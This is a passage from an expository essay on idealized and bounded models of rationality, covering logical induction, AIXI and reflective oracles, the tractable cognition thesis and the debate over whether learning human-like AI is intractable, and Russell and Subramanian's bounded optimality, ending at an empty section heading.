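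The guarantees concern only the long run, so one could replace the first billion days of prices with nonsense and still have a logical inductor. The algorithm also doesn't prioritize particular questions, and a user couldn't direct it to concentrate its computation on Goldbach's conjecture.

Logical induction is about as useless in practice as AIXItl, but unlike AIXI, it describes a reasoner who knows the axioms and has yet to work out their consequences. Its prices on any particular day are computable. The prices it approaches given endless time are limit computable, and they do at least as well as Solomonoff's M, up to a constant factor.

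### AIXI outside its own world

More time would help an agent finish its calculations, but it wouldn't necessarily help the agent predict its equals, because they would have more time as well.

AIXI can't consider the possibility that its environment contains an agent as powerful as itself, because its mixture ξ contains only environments that programs can at least approximate from below, and AIXI is harder to compute than any of them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running them. An embedded agent, by contrast, is part of the world it acts on.

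The difficulty is that no program computes AIXI, so there is no program text for a description of AIXI to contain. Self-description is possible in general, since a program can contain its own complete text, and some programs print it.

One obvious remedy is to apply Solomonoff's M to the whole history, so that the agent predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter found that researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. They studied a simple environment in which each percept repeats the previous action. AIXI's usual mixture learns this rule whatever the actions are. The joint predictor, however, also weights programs by how well they explain the actions. For some uncomputable sequence of actions, it never learns the rule properly, and the probability it gives to the whole series of correct percepts falls to zero.

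This doesn't quite show that the remedy fails, because nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose those actions. Rescaling its predictions to add up to 1 also removes the problem in deterministic environments, though probably not in random ones.

Game theorists encountered a version of the same problem before AIXI existed. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an endlessly repeated game learn to predict one another if each gives some initial probability to what the others will actually do. They called this condition a grain of truth. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

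A small class of strategies can contain best responses to its own members. In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One such class consists of the strategies that cooperate until a chosen round, or until either player defects, and then defect forever. If you expect your opponent to start defecting in round 10, your best response is to start in round 9, which is another strategy in the class.

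The class of all computable strategies is much larger, but it doesn't work because the best response to a mixture of all of them may be uncomputable, as with AIXI. A player who reasons perfectly can therefore play a strategy that an equally careful opponent had ruled out. After Kalai and Lehrer's work, other researchers proved that various kinds of solutions were impossible.

### Reflective oracles

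In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around the difficulty. They imagined a device, called a reflective oracle, that answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the oracle themselves. Each question asks whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above a given number p. The oracle must say yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

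That last exception is enough to handle the usual adversary, a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then does the opposite. No fixed answer can be right. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. No other probability would work. If the oracle returned yes 70% of the time, the program would output 1 only 30% of the time, and the oracle should always have returned no.

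An agent can use the oracle to plan in a world that contains other agents with the same oracle. Suppose it is choosing between actions A and B, whose values lie between 0 and 1. It describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ + (value of A − value of B)/2,

and asks whether this is above ½. If the answer is yes, it chooses A. If the two values are exactly equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because either action is best. In ordinary AIXI, exact ties like this make the best action harder to compute.

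In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) used this idea to construct the class of strategies that a program can follow with the help of a particular reflective oracle, which includes every computable strategy and many others. As Leike explained in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a Bayesian agent that considers this class can have a grain of truth even when its world contains other Bayesian agents of equal power. The reflective oracle also resolves the earlier puzzle about two agents who predict each other perfectly, one wanting to match the other's choice and the other wanting to differ, because it allows both to end up tossing a coin.

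No reflective oracle is computable. If one were, the contrary program could calculate the oracle's probability of answering yes, instead of querying it, and reliably do the opposite. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that a reflective oracle can be limit computable. It doesn't have to solve the halting problem, because it may treat a program that never outputs anything as if it did.

An agent of this kind can therefore be easier to compute than AIXI, even though it considers a richer set of worlds. Wyeth and Hutter note that reflective AIXI has an anytime algorithm, whereas nobody has shown that AIXI has one unless it is allowed to choose slightly suboptimal actions.

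The 2016 solution wasn't complete, according to Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. It concentrated on games whose rules the players don't know, and didn't fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game. The new paper, whose authors include Leike and Taylor, deals with both cases:

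- If the players know the game and repeat it forever, Bayesian players converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. This means that none of them could gain more than some small amount ε by changing strategy alone.
- If they don't know the game, they can use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting for a while as if it were true. In any computable game, the probability that each player is within ε of the best response approaches 1.

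The strategies in the second result are limit computable.

These results require everyone to consult the same oracle. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each asks the oracle which way the other will swerve. "Both left" and "both right" are equally consistent, so the oracle must either favour one or leave both drivers to choose at random. Real drivers need to learn a convention, and it seems to me that a shared oracle assumes part of the explanation of where conventions come from.

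### Agents that predict themselves

The agents in these games still treat their own choices as separate from the world they are predicting. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google, removes this separation. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and predict their own actions along with everything else.

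For such an agent, its own choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of an AI system play the prisoner's dilemma once, with these rewards for the first copy:

| | Second copy cooperates | Second copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| First copy cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| First copy defects | 3 | 0 |

A conventional agent notices that defecting gains 1 more than cooperating whatever the other copy does, so it defects. Suppose instead that the first copy thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will make the same choice. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7 on average, and defecting is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so it cooperates.

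Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to cooperate with a copy of oneself. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, which is to cooperate. Under causal decision theory, only an action's effects count, so each copy should defect because it cannot influence the other. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view for embedded agents. They prove that such agents, if they have a grain of truth, converge to a new kind of approximate equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one given its own beliefs, including those about how its behaviour is related to that of others.

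They also argue that a prior that favours short programs assigns higher probability to agents that resemble one another. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, but describing two copies takes only a little over 1,000. The universe with two copies therefore starts with far more weight.

Like the earlier constructions, this one relies on a reflective oracle for its grain of truth, so the agent's predictions are limit computable at best.

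### Agents smaller than their world

Reflective oracles let an agent consider worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself, but the agent still has unlimited time to think about them. A real agent is a small part of its world. For example, an agent with 10 bits of memory can be in 1,024 different states. A world consisting of that agent and one more bit can be in 2,048 states, so the agent can't have a separate state for every state of the world. Giving the agent more memory doesn't help, because its memory is also part of the world.

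In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton gave the name "big world hypothesis" to the idea that the world is much bigger than the agent. They took it to mean that an agent may be unable to learn the best fixed way of behaving and should keep adjusting to its current situation. Researchers had usually studied the hypothesis by putting an artificial limit on an agent's memory or computing time. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the limit from the agent's position inside the world.

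One of their examples of such a world is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours, yet suitable patterns can carry out any computation. An agent in this world is a pattern in some finite region. It receives inputs from the surrounding cells, changes its internal state and produces outputs. Every agent is limited because its region is always smaller than the grid outside it, but agents have no maximum size.

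Lewandowski and colleagues also proposed a goal for these agents, called interactivity. An agent scores well if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. They proved that an agent's size limits its score and that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could. When they tested neural networks on a task based on this goal, ordinary deep networks had trouble sustaining interactivity. Deep linear networks, which are simpler, did better as their size increased.

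The conclusion that an agent must never stop learning depends on the agent's goal. The counting argument shows that an agent has to leave things out, but the omissions may not affect its task. A thermostat is far smaller than its world and can do its job without learning anything. Interactivity rewards an agent for continuing to find new things to learn, so it isn't surprising that agents that stop learning do badly at it.

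### Whether the ideal models deserve the credit

Defenders of AIXI can reply that the ideal model made these omissions precise. It turned the vague complaint that a mind is part of its world into the mathematical statement that AIXI is not in the class of environments it considers. Researchers could then look for a larger class that would make this statement false, and they found one that is limit computable. The model also allowed Wyeth and Hutter to discover that the case against the obvious remedy was weaker than people had assumed.

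Garrabrant and colleagues describe logical induction as a combination of Solomonoff's method, which pools the predictions of many programs, and the philosopher Haim Gaifman's work on assigning probabilities to logical statements. Their main change was to have the programs look for mistakes in the pooled prediction instead of making complete predictions themselves. They also note that methods of pooling predictions often work well in practice, even though Solomonoff's version is uncomputable, and they hoped that their own method would also inspire practical ones.

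This is a good defence of studying ideal models, but AIXI deserves only part of the credit for revealing these gaps. Hacking described the problem of logical omniscience 33 years before Hutter presented AIXI, and Kalai and Lehrer posed the grain-of-truth problem seven years before. They were working in ordinary probability theory and game theory, which also assume unlimited reasoning but are much simpler. Genewein and colleagues call universal AI "theoretically well understood", which is fair for an agent alone in a computable world but less so for an agent among others as capable as itself.

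The repairs also leave part of the original problem unsolved. Reflective AIXI can reason about its equals, but it still has unlimited computation, so it never has to decide whether a question is worth the computing time, and it has nothing to gain from a faster computer. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a serious limitation, because it is unclear how such an agent would view recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly makes itself more capable.

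## Whether a theory of an actual mind must be tractable

Cognitive scientists propose functions as descriptions of what people compute when they recognise objects, make plans or understand sentences. Many of these functions are intractable, as is AIXI, though nobody offers AIXI as a description of how people think. In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij (2008) defended a principle that would rule out theories that propose intractable functions. In a talk, van Rooij (2018) listed purportedly intractable theories of vision, planning, grammar learning, categorisation and decision-making.

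### The tractable cognition thesis

The thesis is that human cognitive capacities are limited to functions that are tractable to compute. The argument for it is short:

1. A mind is a finite system that can take only so many steps in a second.
2. People exercise their cognitive capacities on large inputs within seconds or minutes.
3. No procedure computes an intractable function quickly on all large inputs.
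4. So a theory that attributes an intractable function to people is false as stated.

The argument applies only when the inputs are large. The imaginary brain that performs 100 steps a second could finish 2ⁿ steps in about ten seconds when n is 10, so the argument doesn't count against a theory about choosing among a handful of options. It applies better to following a conversation, which may draw on thousands of things a person knows. An intractable function can also be easy to compute on many large inputs, so the conclusion follows only if people succeed on the hard ones as well, and much of the dispute is about whether they do.

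Van Rooij considered two definitions of "tractable". The P-cognition thesis uses the standard one, polynomial time. She thought this too strict, because it could exclude theories that are true, and proposed the FPT-cognition thesis instead. FPT stands for fixed-parameter tractable. A parameter k is some feature of the input, and a problem is fixed-parameter tractable for k if a program can solve it in at most

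f(k) · nᶜ

steps, where n is the size of the input and c is a constant. The function f may grow as fast as it likes, but it depends only on k. If k is small, the problem is feasible even when n is large.

For example, suppose a person finds that some pairs of their 100 beliefs contradict each other, and wants to remove all the contradictions by giving up at most k beliefs. This problem is NP-hard in general. With k = 10, trying every set of ten beliefs means checking about 17 trillion sets. A faster method starts with any contradictory pair. At least one of the two beliefs has to go, so the method tries giving up each in turn, and then does the same with another pair that still conflicts. Each attempt ends after giving up at most ten beliefs, so there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts. With 200 beliefs there are still at most 1,024, though each takes longer. But if the person may have to give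 up 50 beliefs, the limit rises to about 10¹⁵.

Under this version, a theory is acceptable if its function is fixed-parameter tractable for some parameter that is small whenever people show the capacity. This makes the theory easier to test, since people should slow down or fail when the parameter is large. But a theorist also needs evidence that the parameter is small in those cases. Every computable problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter is the size of the input, so a proof of fixed-parameter tractability gives a theory little support without that evidence.

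Researchers have applied this kind of analysis to particular theories, such as Dedre Gentner's theory that people understand an analogy, like that between an atom and the solar system, by matching the structures of the two things. Finding the best match is NP-hard, and *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, by van Rooij, Evans and colleagues, shows how to find which restrictions on the inputs would make it tractable. The chapter *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews several cases in which the polynomial version of the thesis fails and the fixed-parameter version works. It also describes a case of social reasoning in which the tasks that seem hardest for people are not the ones with the highest computational complexity.

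### Behaving as if one had done the calculation

The psychologist John Anderson proposed in 1990 that theorists should work out what behaviour would be optimal, given people's goals and environment, and check whether people behave that way. His method, called rational analysis, included a step for making minimal assumptions about computational limits. Nick Chater, Mike Oaksford and colleagues later wrote that "sometimes 'minimal' assumptions will be no assumptions at all". They agreed that the optimal functions were usually intractable, but saw no problem, because people only behave as if they had done the calculations. Similarly, a bird's wing is close to the best aerodynamic design, although the bird knows no aerodynamics.

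In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* (2014), van Rooij, Wright and colleagues distinguished five possible meanings of "as if" and argued that none removes the difficulty.

NP-hardness concerns which output goes with which input, so a brain that always solved an NP-hard problem quickly would be as surprising as a computer that did, even if the brain worked by some physical process that isn't computation. No known physical device does this. People have claimed that soap films can find the shortest network connecting a set of points, which is an NP-hard problem. If you dip two glass plates joined by pegs into soapy water, a film forms that connects the pegs. With more than a few pegs, however, the film often settles into a network that is shorter than any slight variation of it but not the shortest overall.

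An intractable function has no fast procedure of any kind, so the brain couldn't compute it quickly even if, as is plausible, it works unconsciously, through a network of neurons that doesn't resemble a calculation in probability theory. Some psychologists have built models that use random sampling or spreading activation and proved that the models' outputs converge to the optimal ones. But the proofs assume unlimited computation, and the models' speed in small tests doesn't show that they would stay both fast and accurate on larger inputs.

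"As if" could also mean that people use heuristics, that they approximate the function, or that the computation took place over the course of evolution. These proposals are more serious, and each has supporters who don't rely on the phrase.

### Heuristics

A heuristic for a function is a fast procedure that often, but not always, gives the right output. Suppose pineapple on a pizza is worth 5 to a customer, and olives and ham are worth 4 each, but the total drops by 6 for each other topping combined with pineapple. The best pizza has olives and ham and is worth 8. A customer who repeatedly adds whichever topping increases the total most will start with pineapple, find that adding either of the others lowers the total, and stop at 5.

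Many cognitive scientists have kept an intractable function as their account of what people compute and offered a heuristic as their account of how they compute it. In *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010) argued that the two accounts are inconsistent. For example, the first might predict that a customer will choose the best pizza, with olives and ham, while the second predicts that the same customer will add one topping at a time and order pineapple. Either order would confirm one account and refute the other. The heuristic also can't explain how people compute the original function, because it computes a different one.

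The heuristic may rarely be wrong, but if P differs from NP, it must be wrong about infinitely many menus. If it were wrong about only finitely many, we could store the right answers for those menus in a table, look there first and use the heuristic for everything else. This program would solve an NP-hard problem exactly in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. However, the heuristic's mistakes could all involve menus longer than anyone will ever read.

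Van Rooij and colleagues recommend changing the description of what people compute. If customers add one topping at a time, the theory should attribute to them the tractable function that this procedure computes. In their 2014 paper, van Rooij and colleagues also accept an intractable function as a working hypothesis until somebody identifies the right one. Supporters of heuristics can accept this change of description and keep their account of how people choose, giving up only the claim that people choose what is best.

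### Approximations

An approximation, in the strict sense, is a heuristic with a guaranteed limit on how far its output can be from the right one. Some NP-hard problems have good approximations. In the example of the contradictory beliefs, a person could pick a contradictory pair, give up both beliefs, and repeat until no contradictions remain. The person had to give up at least one belief from each of these pairs anyway, so they give up at most twice as many as necessary. This procedure takes polynomial time however large k is.

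Other problems are NP-hard even to approximate, including estimating conditional probabilities in Bayesian networks. In 2011 Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij criticised psychologists who had answered the charge of intractability by saying that the mind approximates Bayesian inference, but had not shown that the approximation was tractable.

An approximation can be close to the optimum by one measure and far from it by another. Suppose the most probable explanation of a patient's symptoms has a probability of 0.30, and another explanation, which involves entirely different diseases, has a probability of 0.29. A doctor who settles on the second has found an explanation almost as probable as the best one, but it gets every disease wrong. A theorist who appeals to approximation therefore has to say what kind of closeness people achieve and show that a fast procedure can achieve it.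 The theory then attributes a tractable task to people and no longer conflicts with the thesis.

### Leaving the work to evolution

We can't avoid the problem by supposing that evolution has already computed the right output for every input, so that people only have to look it up. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that people can understand sentences and categorise collections of objects that neither they nor their ancestors have ever met. There is no limit to how many of these there could be, so evolution can't have stored an answer for each.

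A better proposal is that evolution gave people procedures that are fast by design. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) examined three theories of this kind in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*. On the adaptive toolbox theory, developed by Gerd Gigerenzer and others, people have a collection of simple heuristics that suit their surroundings. On the massive modularity theory, the mind consists entirely of specialised modules, each using only a limited range of information. On the resource rationality theory, people make the best use of limited computation.

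Rich and colleagues asked what problem evolution would have had to solve under each theory. For the toolbox theory, the input is a set of situations and a set of building blocks for heuristics, and the output is a toolbox that does well enough in those situations. They proved that this problem and the corresponding ones for the other two theories are also intractable, so the three theories have moved the difficulty from thinking to evolution. Even if the toolbox were just a subset of 200 ready-made heuristics, there would be about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ possible toolboxes. In their analysis, a mind that always maximised expected utility would be tractable to evolve, but it couldn't finish its calculations.

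However, evolution only had to find a toolbox that worked where our ancestors lived, not a good one for every possible set of situations. It could also improve on toolboxes that already worked, and it had billions of years to do so. Rich and colleagues accept that we rarely know exactly how evolution proceeded. They claim only that citing evolution doesn't yet explain how a mind came to have fast procedures that work.

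### The inputs people actually meet

All these hardness results concern the worst inputs of each size. Satisfiability is NP-hard, yet solvers handle many formulas with millions of variables, and minds may likewise handle many instances of problems that are hard in the worst case. The scenes and sentences people encounter are highly structured, and nobody chose them to be difficult.

Complexity theorists can't rule this out, because they don't know whether NP must contain problems that are hard on typical inputs if P differs from NP. *Relativized Worlds Without Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP* (Watson, 2010) shows why the question is difficult. It describes an imaginary device that all programs could consult, and proves that one standard way of deriving average-case hardness from worst-case hardness would fail if the device existed. Any proof that this method works in our world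 would therefore have to use reasoning that fails when such a device is added, and most proofs in complexity theory use reasoning that still holds.

Van Rooij answers that a theory should then cover only the inputs on which people succeed. This is reasonable, but restricting a theory to "the inputs people actually meet" is not enough, because that doesn't identify what property makes those inputs easy. The fixed-parameter version gives theorists a way to look for that property. Until they find it, the proof of hardness shows only that the theory is too general. The theory may still be right about everything people do in ordinary life.

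### Learning a human-like mind from data

Besold and Robere (2013), in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*, extended the thesis from people to AI. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argued more ambitiously that producing a human-like mind by training a program on human behaviour is intractable, even if such a mind would be tractable to run.

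They imagined an engineer who can draw perfect samples from a distribution D. Each sample is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation described in n bits and b is something a person might do in it. Out of the set B of all possible behaviours, B(s) contains those that people might show in situation s. Given a size limit K, the engineer has to find a program A, at most K bits long, for which

probability that A(s) is in B(s) ≥ |B(s)|/|B| + ε(n).

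A program that guesses would produce a human-like behaviour with probability |B(s)|/|B|. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, guessing works 1% of the time, and A has to beat that only by a small margin ε(n). The engineer needs to succeed only with probability δ(n), and both ε(n) and δ(n) can be as small as 1/n², 1/n³ or any other fixed power of 1/n. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

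To prove it intractable, they used a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which b is a single bit. We know in advance that one of two things is true. Either some fast program of at most k bits always predicts b correctly, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to determine which. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, had proved that this is NP-hard. If a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed, it would solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

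1. Set K equal to k and run the method on samples from D.
2. Test the resulting program on new samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program that does best.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats chance, and "chance" otherwise.

If a perfect program exists, the method has to find one that beats chance at least some of the time. If none exists, no program that short can pass the test. The two cases are far enough apart for the test to work. When n is 10,000, for example, the method's advantage over chance in the first case might be 1/10,000, while the largest advantage any program could have in the second might be about 10⁻³⁰.

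Since the samples are random and Hirahara's proof uses randomness, the conclusion requires an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, namely that randomized programs can't solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Nearly all theorists believe this.

Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that any AI system built in the next few decades would be at best a "decoy", which may seem human-like but is wrong in exponentially many situations. They drew the same conclusion about single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception.

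Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objected that D changes meaning during the argument. It starts as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a program can sample in polynomial time. Hirahara's hard distributions have no known connection with human behaviour. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every such distribution, which Guerzhoy says was already well known. He compares the mistake to calling a particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete, even though formulas whose clauses each join only two variables are easy.

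Guerzhoy also points out that the proof would still work if D contained photographs and their labels. It would then show that learning to classify the photographs in the well-known ImageNet collection is intractable, although neural networks learned to do this in 2012. It would even apply to learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

One might try to repair the proof by finding human behaviour that is impossible to learn. For example, a person with pen and paper can carry out an encryption procedure whose results look random to anyone without the key. Guerzhoy replies that the procedure may become easier to learn if the data include the person's working, and that nobody would expect a program to predict the results if the data leave out a secret key. A repaired proof would also need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. It would have to account for engineers choosing learning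 methods that suit their data, as they did with the networks that classify photographs. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning to behave like a person is tractable.

A remark in Hirahara's paper suggests a further problem. In his hard cases, the perfect program works out whether the number of 1s in certain positions of the input is odd or even. It is easy to find the positions by solving simultaneous equations, but hard to determine whether a much shorter program would do the same job. An engineer who could use a program slightly longer than the description of a single situation would therefore have no difficulty with these distributions, and today's AI models are far larger than such a program.

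Other distributions are hard to learn even without a tight limit on the program's size, but the known proofs assume that certain problems, such as breaking codes, are hard on typical inputs. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima prove that NP is hard on average if and only if a related learning task is, namely estimating the length of the shortest program that describes the data well. Their result doesn't concern human behaviour either.

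Language models also provide some direct evidence that human writing is more predictable to a learner than the distributions in the proof. They choose from tens of thousands of words, yet predict the next word of an unfamiliar article far better than chance, and AI-by-Learning requires only better-than-chance performance. This doesn't make the models human-like, and success at one input size can't show how the difficulty grows with larger inputs.

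Van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has proved that training will produce human-level AI, and anyone who calls that outcome inevitable needs an argument for it, but this doesn't show that training will fail. The fixed-parameter version of van Rooij's thesis allows a mind to compute a function that is hard in general, as long as the inputs it meets are of an easy kind. Engineers can argue that learning from human behaviour is also hard in general but easy on the inputs that arise in practice, and the 2024 proof doesn't rule this out.

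### Descriptions and standards

The thesis limits what we can truthfully say people compute, but not the standards by which we judge them. As van Rooij and colleagues put it in their paper on heuristics, "Tractability is a property of functions, not normative stories." The customer who ordered pineapple didn't choose the best pizza, so a theory on which customers always do is false. Olives and ham would still have been better, worth 8 to the customer instead of 5.

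Coherent belief, Solomonoff induction and AIXI can therefore remain ideals, whatever other problems they have. But the thesis counts against the claim that brains perform exact Bayesian inference on networks of every kind, and even more strongly against attributing an uncomputable function to a brain, because that objection doesn't depend on any conjecture about P and NP.

Rational analysis is harder to classify because it uses a standard to arrive at a description. It starts with what would be optimal and infers that people do something close to it. If the optimal function is intractable, this inference needs extra support, such as evidence that the inputs people face are easy or that a fast heuristic does nearly as well on them. The optimal function can still explain why people use a particular heuristic. For example, adding toppings one at a time may be a good habit because on most menus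 it produces a pizza close to the best one, even if nobody ever works out which pizza is best.

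## Standards of rationality that count the cost of thinking

Which pizza is best doesn't depend on how long it takes to find, but a customer who takes all evening to choose has still made a mistake. This mistake is overlooked if only the final choice is evaluated, so in several theories, rationality depends on both the choice and the thinking that led to it.

Suppose somebody who thinks about a question for t seconds answers it correctly with probability 1 − 0.5e^(−t). A guess is right half the time, and more thought always helps. If a right answer is worth 1 and each second costs 0.1, thinking for t seconds is worth

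1 − 0.5e^(−t) − 0.1t

on average. Further thought raises the accuracy at a rate of 0.5e^(−t) per second, which falls to the cost of 0.1 at t = ln 5, or about 1.6 seconds.

| Seconds of thought | Chance of being right | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.72 |
| 1.6 | 90% | 0.74 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 0.497 |

After five seconds of thought, the answer is almost certain to be right, but it is worth slightly less than an immediate guess once the cost of thinking is counted. Without that cost, there would be no best time to stop thinking.

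### Satisficing and type II rationality

From the 1950s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that people and firms have too little time and computing power to find their best option. He proposed that they satisfice, which means setting an aspiration level and taking the first option that reaches it. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer of at least £380,000.

If offers are spread evenly between £300,000 and £400,000 and each costs £2,000 to obtain, the best level is £380,000. At that level, the next offer has a one in five chance of being higher, by £10,000 on average, so the expected gain from seeking it is £2,000, the same as its cost. Simon's seller doesn't need to calculate this, and can instead raise the level after a few good offers and lower it after a few bad ones.

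In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) considered satisficing useful for describing real decision-makers, but found no general account in Simon's work of how to design a good decision-maker. For some problems, one can calculate the best aspiration level while holding the rest of the agent's design fixed.

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good came closer to a general standard by distinguishing type I rationality, the ordinary maximisation of expected utility, from type II rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". In the example above, a type II agent stops after 1.6 seconds.

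Russell and Subramanian objected that Good seemed to require the best deliberation for each decision. In chess with a time limit, this would mean examining whichever lines of play lead to the best move before time runs out. Those lines differ in every position, and finding them could take more computation than finding a good move.

### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian proposed choosing the best program for the agent instead of the best deliberation for each decision. At every time step, the agent's machine M runs its program l for a limited number of instructions and outputs an action, or nothing if the program is still calculating. Meanwhile the world carries on. The resulting history has some utility, and V(l, M, E) is the average utility over the environments E that the agent might face. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

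l_opt = argmax of V(l, M, E) over all l in L_M,

where L_M is the set of programs that M can run, and "argmax" means the program with the highest value.

A perfectly rational agent would instead have the best of all functions from histories to actions, including functions that M could never carry out in time. A program that plays chess by searching to the end of the game computes the right moves, but in a tournament it would lose on time during its first move. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected result in the tournament, so a bounded-optimal program exists. (AIXItl is not designed to meet this standard, since it limits the running time of each candidate program but ignores the time it spends running all of them.)

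Resource limits can also change which behaviour is rational. Suppose two players know they will play exactly 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. If both can reason without limit, they will defect in the last round, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first. A player with too few internal states to count the rounds can't follow this plan. Abraham Neyman stated in 1985, and Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1994, that almost complete cooperation can then be an equilibrium. The result holds even for players with many more states than rounds, as long as the number of states grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds.

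### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has a choice of neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. It must act before the next letter arrives.

If the arrival time is known, the best program runs the most accurate network that can finish before then. If each second carries a fixed penalty, the best program runs the network whose accuracy minus its total time penalty is highest, as in the calculation that gave 1.6 seconds. But if the arrival time is uncertain, it can be better to run several networks in turn and act on the best result so far.

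For example, suppose a fast network takes 1 second and reads 40% of postcodes correctly, while a slow one takes 5 seconds and reads 80%. Each letter must be sorted before the next one arrives, which is equally likely to happen at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The fast network alone sorts 36% of letters correctly, because it finishes in time nine times out of ten. The slow network alone sorts 40%. Running the fast network and then the slow one sorts 52%.

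In a simulation with 40 networks, Russell and Subramanian found that the best sequence scored about 7% higher than the best single network, on the same hardware, when letters arrived about six times a minute. Its advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable. They had assumed a formula for the networks' accuracy, so the 7% doesn't describe any real sorter, but they could prove that their sequence was the best possible. There are about a trillion ways to select networks from a set of 40, but their method needs only about a million steps because it builds longer sequences from the best shorter ones.

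### Optimality up to a faster machine

For most tasks nobody can identify the very best program, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker standard. Complexity theorists ignore constant factors in running time, and asymptotic bounded optimality similarly ignores constant factors in the speed of the machine. A program l meets it if there are constants k and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > n₀.

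Here kM is the machine M running k times as fast, and V* is a program's value in the worst environment of complexity n. In complex enough environments, the program therefore does as well on kM as any other program does on M.

This standard makes it possible to build a program for an unknown deadline. The program runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 seconds and so on, in that order, on a machine four times as fast. If the deadline turns out to be 9 seconds, the faster machine has time for 36 seconds' worth of the original machine's computation. The first five programs need at most 31 of those seconds, so the 16-second program has finished, and its answer is at least as good as that of any 9-second program. As with Levin search, though, the guarantee is useless if the constant is enormous.

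### Deciding how long to think

Working out how long to think also takes time. Suppose that in the opening example it takes 3 seconds to calculate that 1.6 seconds of thinking is best. Those 3 seconds reduce the value from 0.74 to 0.44, so guessing at once would have been better. But discovering this also takes thought, as does deciding whether that thought is worthwhile, and so on. An agent that needed a justified decision before every stage of thinking could therefore never start.

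Bounded optimality avoids this regress because V counts all the time a program spends, for whatever purpose. A program that recalculates the best stopping time for every question scores 0.44, while one that always stops after 1.6 seconds scores 0.74, even though it never calculates whether 1.6 seconds is the right choice. Someone who expects a thousand such questions can also do the calculation once, which lowers the score by 0.0003 per question.

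Programs can still benefit from some metareasoning, which is reasoning about their own reasoning. For example, a chess program might stop searching early when one move is obviously best. Checking for such a move has to take less time than it saves.

This answers the regress as an objection to the standard, but it gives little help to someone deciding whether to keep thinking about an unfamiliar problem. They have to estimate what further thought would reveal. Good called such estimates dynamic probabilities, because they change through thought alone. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that they can't be expected to obey the laws of probability, since obeying those laws takes computation. At some point the person has to rely on a rule they haven't examined, and even a rule that works well on average may be wrong in this case.

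### Resource-rational analysis

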